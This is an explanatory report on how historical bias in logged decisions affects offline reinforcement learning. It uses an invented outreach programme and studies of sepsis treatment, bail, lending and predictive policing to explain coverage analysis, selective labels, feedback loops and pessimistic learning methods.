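# Historical bias in logged decision data, and how coverage analysis shows where a learned policy is unreliable

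## Learning a policy from records of past decisions

Hospitals, lenders, courts and care programmes keep records of what they decided in each case and what happened afterwards. Machine learning can turn these records into a rule for future decisions. But the records also reflect the habits and prejudices of the people who made the decisions, a pattern called historical bias, and a rule learned from them can repeat it. Coverage analysis is one way to find where this bias makes a learned rule unreliable. It checks how often the records for each group of people contain the actions the new rule would take. If staff rarely offered a service to a group, there are few records of how its members fared with it, so past inequality often shows up as a gap in the data, though some kinds of bias leave no gap.

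A logged dataset is a fixed record of past cases, each with what the decision makers knew, what they did and what followed. Learning a rule from such a record alone is called offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, sees which ones earn a high score, and takes those more often. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as finding the best rule possible from a static dataset, without trying any new actions. The paper adds that this may be the only option in medicine, since nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients.

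### An outreach programme

This report uses the same invented example throughout to explain its terms. A health plan has 2,500 members with high medical needs, 2,000 in group A and 500 in group B. Its care workers gave each member either a home visit or a phone call, and the plan then recorded whether the member stayed out of hospital.

| Group | Members | Got a visit | Of these, stayed out of hospital | Got a call | Of these, stayed out of hospital | Success rate under past practice |
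|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 700 | 75% |
| B | 500 | 10 | 7 | 490 | 294 | 60.2% |

Each entry in the plan's log contains one case (a member, with whatever features the plan recorded), one action (visit or call) and one outcome. The behaviour policy is the rule or habit the care workers used to choose between visiting and calling. It need not be written down, and may result from many workers' separate judgements and the limits of a travel budget.

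An analyst can usually estimate the propensity of each action, which is the probability that the past decision makers chose it for a given kind of case. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, estimated hospital clinicians' propensities with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar patients on record and uses the treatments they got.

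The candidate policy is the learned policy being considered for use. In the example, it assigns everyone a visit. An algorithm might arrive at this policy because, in both groups, members who were visited did better than members who only got a call. But the ten visits in group B may be too few to support that conclusion. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how a different, candidate policy would perform, and most of the difficulty comes from cells with few records, like this one.

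In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used logs from a programme for members of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Each week, the programme's teams decide whom to contact and how. The log records nine types of action, ranging from a text message to a home visit and including doing nothing for now. The researchers treat the behaviour policy as unknown and score a policy by the adverse events, such as acute medical episodes, that follow its actions.

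### One decision or a sequence of them

In the invented example, the plan acts once per member and then closes the case. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, its distinguishing feature is that the action does not affect the situation in which the next decision arises.

Many decisions can affect later ones. Rawat describes Fast Track, a randomised study in the United States that aims to prevent conduct disorders in children. At the end of each school semester, a family counsellor answers six questions about how the family is doing, and the total determines how many home visits the family gets the next semester. Those visits may change the next total, and so the number of later visits, and all of this affects how the child turns out.

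In such a process, the state is a summary of what the decision maker knows when deciding, which here is the family's scores and visits so far. The reward is a number that measures how good the result of a step was, and it may be zero at every step but the last. The horizon is the number of decisions in the sequence. A policy maps each state to an action, and a good policy produces a high total reward over the horizon.

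Sequences make learning from logs harder in two ways. First, two visit levels over six semesters allow 64 possible schedules, and the log records the result of only one for each family. Second, mistakes build up, because a single mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the log, where the program has no examples to follow. Levine and colleagues present a theorem for a case that should be easy, in which an expert has marked the best action for every state in the log and the program only has to imitate. If the program errs at a rate ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can instead act and have the expert mark the new states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. For an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, H²ε is 4 and Hε is 0.2.

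### The sepsis studies

Much of the research on these problems uses one medical task, the treatment of sepsis (infection with organ failure). Intensive-care doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses remain uncertain. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, learned a dosing policy from hospital records, and most later work copies their set-up. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the same system, reports that the training data covered 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The system divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each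 block.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a close variant with 19,275 patients and 47 recorded features. Each of the two treatments has five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that physicians gave, so there are 25 possible actions at every step. The reward is zero until the last step, where it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not. A stay can have up to 20 steps, which allows 25²⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁷) treatment sequences, but the data include fewer than 20,000 patients.

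Studies differ in the length of their time steps, the scale of the reward and the definition of survival. Of 13 earlier papers that Sun and Tang tabulate, ten used only four-hour steps. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV records and one-hour steps, still with 25 actions. The scale of the reward is arbitrary. Komorowski and colleagues let the total range from −100 to +100, while *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) gives 15 for survival and −15 for death. The definition of survival matters more. Komorowski and colleagues aimed at survival to 90 days, while Sun and Tang counted patients who were alive at discharge or at the end of a record that covers at most 80 hours.

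### Why the records cannot answer directly

If a member of group B got a phone call and ended up in hospital, the log doesn't show whether a visit would have kept her out. It records only her outcome after the call. However large a log is, it records each person's outcome only under the decision that was actually made.

A candidate policy is only worth having if it does something different from past practice. Judging it therefore means answering what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not show. The more the policy departs from past practice, the more its value depends on the answers. A learner that could act would test its predictions by trying those actions, but an offline learner cannot, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

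Analysts use the outcomes of members who got a visit to estimate how members who did not would have fared with one. Done naively, this goes wrong in a program like Fast Track, where families get more visits because they score worse. Families with many visits already differ from families with few before any visit takes place. Rawat notes that a regression of the final outcome on the number of visits has the same flaw, because the visit count reflects prior need as well as treatment.

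### Three assumptions

Borrowing is sound only under certain conditions. The first is coverage: the records must contain the actions that the candidate policy would take, in the cases where it would take them. Statisticians call this overlap or positivity. In symbols, if the candidate policy takes action *a* in case *x* with a probability above zero, the behaviour policy must have done so too. Rawat separates this minimal condition from a practical one, that the propensity should not be very small either, because a stand-in group of three people is not much of a stand-in. (The effective sample size, a later topic, puts a number on this.)

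Coverage depends on which policy is being considered. The outreach log would have plenty of data for a policy that calls everyone but little for one that visits everyone. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, contrasts data that cover every conceivable policy, a condition few real datasets could meet, with data that cover just one. Coverage is usually measured by comparing how often the policy would reach a given state and take a given action with how often that combination appears in the data, and taking the largest ratio of the first to the second. If no one in group B had ever been visited, this ratio would be infinite for the policy that visits everyone. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, such as that group B responds to visits as group A does.

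The second assumption is that there are no unrecorded confounders. A confounder is something that influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as severity of illness. Gottesman and colleagues point out that sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analyst who ignores severity may conclude that a helpful treatment increases deaths. If severity is in the data, the analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that in medicine, the assumption requires the data to capture all the information that clinicians use to choose a treatment. This is hard to achieve, and one sepsis study, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, lists antimicrobial decisions and clinicians' own judgement among the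 things its records may not fully capture. In the outreach example, a care worker may have visited the people who sounded confused on the phone, but the log has no field for this.

No statistical test can confirm this assumption from the data alone. Gottesman and colleagues say one has to argue for it from knowledge of the field. Even a randomised trial may not guarantee that it holds. Rawat discusses a depression trial of 4,041 adults that assigned specific treatments at random, but only within the preferences patients had stated. The choice between switching treatment and adding a second one was not random, so comparing the two still depends on the records containing whatever drove that choice.

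Recording a confounder is also not enough if the state summary then discards it. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. This suggests that a seemingly arbitrary step in preparing the data can determine what the policy recommends, though it does not prove that any particular confounder was lost.

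The third assumption is that the recorded outcome measures what matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes what people care about, such as a disease or future job performance, from the proxy label in an existing dataset. Staying out of hospital is a proxy for health, but a poor one for a member who fell ill and couldn't get to a hospital. Sometimes the outcome is missing for part of the population. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

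Formal treatments tend to leave this third assumption implicit and list a different one. For single decisions, *DOLCE* (2025) lists coverage, the absence of unrecorded confounders, and consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the result of the recorded action. Consistency requires an action label to mean the same thing everywhere. If a "home visit" lasted an hour in group A and ten minutes in group B, the log would record two different actions under one name.

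### Historical bias, noise and change over time

Historical bias in decision records is a pattern produced by unequal past treatment or unequal measurement, and gathering more records in the same way does not remove it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) limits the term to cases where the data are perfectly measured and sampled but the world itself was not as it should be, and gives faulty measurement a separate name. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes a variable that depends on a sensitive characteristic when in principle it should not. A well-known example is the tool Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 to rate job applicants' résumés, which was trained on ten years of the company's own hiring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that no data-quality programme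 corrects such a bias, because the data are not wrong. The wider definition is more useful for decision logs, because staff often also recorded less about the people who got less treatment.

Sampling noise is a different problem. According to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, a random error may distort any one result but balances out on average, while bias distorts systematically. Seven of the ten visited members in group B stayed out of hospital, but in another ten it might have been five or nine. More visits would reduce this noise. If the plan gathered ten times as many records in the same way, group B would have 100 visits and 4,900 calls. The success rate among visited members would be steadier, which helps a little with thin coverage, but visits would be just as rare. If care workers had picked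 those few members for reasons that no one recorded, the larger log would also contain the same bias, and the results would look more precise than they were.

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector often misses women's smiles, and she fixes the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rates women as less suitable. He also collects more records of women, but this doesn't help because the new ratings come from the same kind of assessor.

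Change over time is a separate problem, because records that describe their own period fairly can still mislead once the population or the practice has changed. Suresh and Guttag remark that data on Boston from thirty years ago will probably not reflect the city today. The sepsis policies trained on admissions from 2001 to 2012 also have this problem. Newer records fix it, but they do not fix historical bias if the staff who produce them still treat the groups as their predecessors did.

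## How past bias gets into the records

The outreach log contains only ten home visits to members of group B because care workers chose to make only ten. Choosing an action less often for one group is the most direct way for past bias to enter a log. Bias can also enter when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, and when one year's records influence the next year's decisions.

### Unequal choice of action

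Care workers visited half of group A but only 2% of group B. If the two groups needed visits equally, the workers treated similar people differently.

Pain treatment is a useful real example because patients rate their own pain, which gives researchers a rough measure of need. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an emergency-department study of men and women with similar pain scores. Staff gave a painkiller to 60% of the women and 67% of the men, and an opioid to 45% of the women and 56% of the men. The women also waited longer. Insurance and language seem to matter too. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) lists Medicaid insurance and a preference for Spanish, alongside Black and Hispanic race, as established risk factors for getting lower priority in emergency departments.

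Gaps of this size would hardly affect coverage, since a log in which 45% of women got an opioid still has plenty of women who got one. But a program that imitated the staff would reproduce the gap.

In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) looked for unequal treatment in sepsis care. To compare two groups, such as men and women, they train a neural network on the men's records to predict doctors' doses from patients' hourly measurements. They then give it the women's measurements. Its output estimates what the doctors would have given a man in the same condition, so a difference from what the woman actually received suggests unequal treatment. The researchers also propose inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain the doctors' actions.

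The researchers prepared two sets of records, one of 9,306 intensive-care cases from MIMIC-IV and one of 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital system. Both cover 72 hours in hourly steps and use the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The network predicted the doctors' choices fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

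But Jeong and colleagues leave the comparison their study was designed for, measuring the distance between predicted and actual treatment, to future work. Their findings by group come from looking at graphs of doses over time. Women generally got less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar until late in the treatment. Racial groups showed different patterns for both treatments, but the paper does not describe them further. The researchers also name insurance as something to compare and collected it for the Mass General Brigham patients, but they report no result for it.

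Unrecorded severity could easily explain the difference in vasopressors, and so could recorded severity, because the graphs don't adjust doses for how ill the patients were. In *Sex differences in sepsis outcomes across the lifespan*, a study of 159,684 German sepsis patients, men and women differed in both treatment and health. Hospitals treated 29.7% of the women in intensive care, against 37.9% of the men, and put 21.1% of the women on a ventilator, against 28.8%. But the women were almost four years older on average, and 45% had depended on care before they fell ill, against 33% of the men. Fewer of them had septic shock (11.9% against 13.8%), in which blood pressure falls so far that patients need vasopressors. The women's rate of intensive care was 22% lower than the men's and their rate of shock only 14% lower, so shock alone probably doesn't account for the gap in intensive care.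 Age and frailty might account for the rest, for example if frail patients more often declined intensive care.

The comparison that Jeong and colleagues planned would narrow this down, because it would match patients with others who had similar values on about 40 recorded features. It would still miss anything a doctor noticed at the bedside but did not record. It would also miss anyone whom staff wrongly kept out of intensive care, because the MIMIC-IV records cover only people the hospital had already admitted there. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) warn more generally in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a model can pass a fairness test on the people it is applied to, while the test overlooks unfairness in how those people were selected.

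### Unequal treatment or unequal need

Differences in past treatment may also reflect real differences in need. In *Factors Underlying Racial Disparities in Sepsis Management*, DiMeglio, Dubensky and colleagues (2018) note that people often attribute racial differences in sepsis to systemic bias, while a growing literature points to patient, community and hospital factors. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* supports the second explanation. It found similar intensive-care treatment and mortality across ethnic groups among more than 17,000 patients in many US hospitals, and concluded that the unequal outcomes are a problem for public health rather than for intensive care.

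That study included only 146 Native Americans, too few to rule out a moderate difference. It also adjusted mortality for ventilation and vasopressor use, and if staff gave these treatments unequally, the adjustment could remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure. A November 2025 review, *Interventions to improve racial and ethnic equity in critical care*, calls disparities in critical care well documented. It reports, for example, that Black patients are less likely to get timely antibiotics and Hispanic patients are more likely to get deep sedation. The two papers could both be right, since care can be equal in some respects and unequal in others.

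Sometimes a difference in treatment could reflect either bias or medical need. *Potential source of bias in AI models* examined 15,601 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. On the first day, non-White patients received a median of 2,060 ml of fluid and White patients 1,690 ml. The median organ failure score was 6 in every group, which suggests that equally ill patients were treated differently. But non-White patients also had slightly more lactate in their blood (2.5 against 2.2 mmol/L), a sign of poor circulation and a reason to give fluid. The database has no record of fluids given before intensive care. If non-White patients had received less by then, the extra fluid may have made up for it.

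Adjusting for a recorded severity score can hide bias, because staff assign some of these scores themselves. If nurses tend to score one group too low, two children with the same triage score may not be equally ill. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), a study of a children's emergency department in Boston, lists triage scores and test orders among the decisions that may be biased before the admission decision. It therefore measures differences in those earlier decisions separately from differences in admission among children with the same score.

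Small datasets can also leave it unclear whether a bias exists. *Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department* followed 385 children and found no statistically significant difference by race in the time to antibiotics. Its best estimate was that Black children got them 12 minutes sooner than White children, but the 95% interval ran from about 37 minutes sooner to 13 minutes later. The data are therefore consistent with either a modest delay for Black children or no delay.

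Even a large log may not show why the outreach workers visited 1,000 members in group A and only ten in group B. Perhaps they visited exactly those members who sounded confused on the phone. Or perhaps confusion was equally common in both groups, but the workers avoided group B's neighbourhood. The log does not record confusion, so it could be identical in both cases.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference in recorded outcomes between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out may take a specially planned experiment. One type of experiment gives clinicians descriptions of invented patients that differ only in sex or race. In a study of this kind on back pain, also summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, only female clinicians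 gave female patients higher ratings than male patients for antidepressants and mental-health referral. Unequal need cannot explain that result, though clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

The reason for the gap doesn't affect measured coverage, because group B has ten visits either way. It does affect how much we can learn from those visits. If the workers picked confused members, we can infer little about the other 490 members from the ten outcomes.

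### Outcomes seen under only one decision

In the outreach programme, the plan records hospital stays after visits and after calls. Where labels are selective, as in lending, an organisation sees the outcome only if it decides one way. A firm sees the work of only the people it hires. In medicine, a patient who never gets a test has no result, and analysts often count the missing result as negative, so a group that doctors test less can look healthier than it is.

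Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail as their main example. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) also studied bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, because the judge's decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. An algorithm could make that prediction too, but it could learn only from the outcomes of defendants whom earlier judges released.

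A model trained on such outcomes estimates a different probability from the one the court wants. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), the court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a bad outcome Y for someone with recorded features X. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability among people with those features whom a judge decided to release (D = 1). Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 60 who seem steady in court, and six of them fail to return, a rate of 10%. If 12 of the 40 kept in jail would also have failed to return, the true rate for all 100 is 18%.

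Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge with similar cases releases 80. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the ten riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to return to court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so it can test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge but not one that is more lenient.

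D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same limit while consulting for a company that made very small loans. He could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer approved and the algorithm would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that an officer refused and the algorithm would have approved. Without further assumptions, an analyst can give only a range for how well the algorithm would have done.

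Rejected applicants can therefore form a region with no outcomes. A standard correction for a skewed sample weights each recorded person by one divided by their probability of entering the record, so a person with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten people. This fails if the probability is zero, because there is nobody to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, the data on released defendants will contain no cases like theirs, however much is collected. A lender that refused everyone from one district would create the same gap for its residents.

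Few lenders find out whether the applicants they reject would have repaid, because doing so means approving people they expect to default. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications at random in Spain. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) compared these with Monedo's ordinary records in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Among 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of those it approved at random. Monedo had rejected another 18,047 applicants, so their repayment outcomes are unknown.

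On average, the lender had turned down worse risks, so its refusals were not arbitrary. But selection does not explain the whole gap between 39% and 66%. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate among accepted and rejected applicants together would be only 58%. The data probably leave out many rejections, because accepted applicants make up 69% of these two groups, while Monedo's past approval rates were between 20% and 40%.

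Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew everyone's outcome. No accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 for one feature, although the population as a whole was densest in that range. When they tested the scoring model on accepted applicants, the estimated bad-loan rate among the people it would approve was 1.4%. When they tested it on new applicants from the whole population, that rate was 21%.

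Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways to fill in the missing outcomes in such a region, but they trust neither. One is to extrapolate by fitting a model to released defendants and applying it to everyone, though models often do badly on cases unlike those they learned from. The other is to assume that past decision makers were right and that everyone they detained would have offended.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried a limited form of the second approach on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data cover 83,311 referrals for 47,305 children, but they show whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only if a call worker chose to investigate. The researchers first estimated the probability that staff would investigate each call. When that probability was below 5% and staff did not investigate, they assumed that the child would not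 have been placed. This made little difference on the real data because staff were rarely so sure that a call needed no investigation. It made a large difference on partly artificial data, in which those calls were harmless by design and a model trained only on observed outcomes had misjudged many of them.

This method depends on experts agreeing because they are right. If all the call workers underrated the danger in one kind of family, the method would record their mistake as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared bias to later work, but evidence from the courts suggests that it deserves attention. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*).

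### Feedback from one round to the next

Organisations often retrain a program on records that its own earlier advice helped to produce. Police patrols are the standard example. Software predicts where crime will occur, officers go there, and the crimes they discover become part of the data for the next prediction.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, here called north and south. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every morning someone draws a ball, and the officer patrols the district it came from. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

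Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but past records give north six balls and south four. To keep the arithmetic short, let every patrol discover one crime. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Balls in the morning (north, south) | Chance of patrolling north | Officer goes | Balls in the evening (north, south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | 60% | North | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 4 | 64% | North | 8, 4 |
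| 3 | 8, 4 | 67% | South | 8, 5 |
| 4 | 8, 5 | 62% | North | 9, 5 |

Nothing in this process moves the share back towards 50%. On the first morning, the expected share for north at the end of the day is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is still exactly 60%. Over many days the share settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. Starting with six balls for north and four for the other district, it ends up between about 45% and 75% roughly two times in three. The officer never learns that the districts are alike, which the records would have shown if he had chosen between them by tossing a fair coin.

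If the districts differ even slightly, the result is worse. If a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in north and 11% in south, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go south 52.4% of the time. But when south gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of new records, because officers go there more often and find slightly more on each visit. At 90% of patrols, it produces 90.8% of new records. Because south's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, its share of patrols keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100%.

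They then gave the urn real starting numbers from Oakland, California. The district with the most recorded incidents began with 609 balls, and the district with the second most began with 379. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. The same thing happened when they paired it with a randomly chosen district that began with seven balls, where the first district's correct share was 61%. The first district did have moderately more drug use, but the loop sent it every patrol. When they ran PredPol, a commercial program, on the same data, the patrol shares instead varied widely from run to run.

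Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, because people can report a crime regardless of where the police are. With reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the researchers' formula applied to the Oakland figures gives the first district about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, or 66% instead of 61%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

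The outreach plan could create its own feedback loop. Suppose it divides next year's 1,010 visits between the groups in proportion to this year's successful visits, 800 in group A and 7 in group B. Group B would get about nine visits instead of ten. If the success rates stayed at 80% for group A and 70% for group B, group B would get about eight visits the year after, and fewer each year after that.

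Some feedback loops don't keep getting worse. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, each round's scoring model chose which applicants got loans, and the next model was trained on their repayments. The model improved as the data grew, but the bad-loan rate among the applicants it selected stayed about six percentage points higher than for a model trained on every applicant's outcomes.

Ensign and colleagues also found that this bias can be corrected by discarding discovered crimes more often in the places where police go more often. If north gets 90 patrols and south 10, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime, the expected records are nine and one. Dropping 90% of north's records and 10% of south's leaves 0.9 for each, which correctly shows equal crime. The equivalent correction in the outreach programme is to compare success rates, 80% and 70%, instead of the counts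 of 800 and 7. This works only while visits to group B continue, because without them group B has no success rate to compare.

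## What learning methods do where the records are thin

The outreach log's only records of visits to group B come from ten members. Offline learning methods fall into three broad families, which handle such sparse data differently. Imitation copies what the care workers did. Unconstrained value learning estimates how well each action would work and picks the action with the highest estimate, however few records support it. Pessimistic learning lowers its estimate for an action that has few records, so it tends to choose actions the care workers often took.

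### Copying past practice

Behaviour cloning, the usual form of imitation, trains a model to predict what staff did in each case, and the model then takes the predicted action. The training does not use outcomes. In the outreach example, a model that reproduced the propensities would visit half of group A and 2% of group B, and about 75% of group A and 60% of group B would again stay out of hospital. A model that always took the most frequent action would phone all of group B. In group A it could either visit or phone, because the records contain 1,000 of each.

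Copying past decisions works well if those decisions were good. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note that copying needs few records when an expert made the decisions. But they prove that always taking the most frequent action can leave a loss that no amount of data removes, because the model never corrects the cases in which staff usually chose the worse action. Ten times as many outreach records would only help the model copy the 2% more exactly.

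### Overestimating untried actions

A method has to use the outcomes to improve on past practice. Q-learning does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and the best-looking actions after that. For each logged step, it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward for the step, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

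Choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to overstate that value when records are thin. Suppose that 25 treatments, the number in the sepsis studies, all succeed 60% of the time, and that the log has ten cases of each. By chance, the best-looking treatment will show a success rate of about 88% on average. In a sequence of decisions, the learner uses that inflated figure to estimate the value of the previous step, and so on back to the first. An offline learner can't try the treatment and observe that it fails 40% of the time, so nothing corrects the estimate.

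More data does not reliably solve the problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any log size of 500 records or more, there is a two-action problem in which picking the action with the higher observed average yields a reward almost 0.3 lower, on average, than the better action would, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a large log may contain the worse action only once or twice. If the log contains no examples of an action in some state, a neural network will still output a value for that action, extrapolated from other patients and treatments.

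When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis records, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records show poor results for treatment but include almost no equally ill patients who went untreated. Suppose 60% of the treated patients die. If survival scores +100 and death scores −100, treatment averages −20, and the algorithm will recommend no treatment whenever it estimates that option's value above −20. Patients with milder illness often got little treatment and mostly survived, so their records could easily push the estimate that high.

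The same researchers illustrate how large the overestimation can be. In their cohort, 21% of patients died, so the physicians' policy was worth about 30 points after discounting later rewards. If no patients had died and stays had been the usual length, it would have been worth about 50. Using a model built from the records, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 70.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) reported that its Q-network departed from physicians' choices for the sickest patients. It attributed this to the small number of records for those patients and warned against relying on the policy for them. Having few records can also cause errors in a simulator. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes a simulator built from sepsis data in which some treatments occurred only a few times and always with a good outcome, so those treatments always cured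 the patient in the simulator.

### Choosing by a cautious estimate

A pessimistic method ranks actions by a lower estimate instead of the average. For a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, one option is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate that behaves reasonably even with few cases. For an observed rate p among n cases, with z = 1.96, the lower end is

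[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For the ten visits in group B, this is (0.700 + 0.192 − 0.343) / 1.384, or 0.397.

| Group and action | Records | Observed success rate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, visit | 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.774 | 0.824 |
| A, call | 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.728 |
| B, visit | 10 | 0.700 | 0.397 | 0.892 |
| B, call | 490 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.642 |

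For group A, the cautious learner compares 0.774 for a visit with 0.671 for a phone call and chooses visits. For group B, it compares 0.397 with 0.556 and chooses phone calls. This strengthens the past pattern, since the care workers visited ten members of group B and the new policy would visit none. If the observed rates are right, success would rise from 75% to 80% in group A and fall from 60.2% to 60% in group B, widening the gap from about 15 percentage points to 20.

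The learner chooses calls for group B, even though visits had the higher success rate there, because the group received few visits in the past and the learner therefore has few records of them. If eight of the ten visited members had stayed out of hospital, the same 80% as in group A, the lower end of the interval for visits would be 0.490 and the learner would still choose calls. With 35 successes in 50 visits, which matches the observed 70% rate, the lower end would be 0.562 and the learner would choose visits.

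The caution is still reasonable. If visits worked no better than calls in group B, with a true success rate of 60%, seven or more successes out of ten would still occur 38% of the time. The ten outcomes are therefore only weak evidence that visits help in group B, though the choice of calls is not evidence that they fail there. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it would be just as wide if the workers had picked the ten members most likely to do well.

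A program that is allowed to try actions instead ranks them by the upper end, as *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains. In group B, the upper end is 0.892 for visits and 0.642 for the alternative, so the program would choose visits and find out how well they work. The same ten records lead to opposite recommendations depending on whether the program can gather new data.

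Conservative Q-learning is a common pessimistic method for sequences of decisions. It adds one term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of all actions and another that raises the values of the actions staff took, so a rarely used action ends up with a low value. Some methods exclude actions with no records. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the policy cannot recommend vasopressors in a state where no recorded patient got them. Under the same rule, a policy learned from outreach records with no visits to group B could not recommend visiting that group.

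### All three on the same ventilator records

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) compares the three families on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. The methods tested were behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning and an unconstrained double deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning meant to reduce overestimation. Every four hours, a policy chose one of seven levels for each of three ventilator settings, which gives 343 possible combinations.

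The unconstrained network often chose breaths of more than 15 ml of air per kilogram of ideal body weight, which can injure the lungs. The usual range is 4 to 8 ml. The estimated average value of its policy was also above 1, although no patient's total reward could exceed 1. The overestimate was worse for the roughly 25% of patients with at least one extreme measurement. Conservative Q-learning's estimates stayed below 1 for patients with and without extreme measurements, and most of its choices were within the ranges physicians used.

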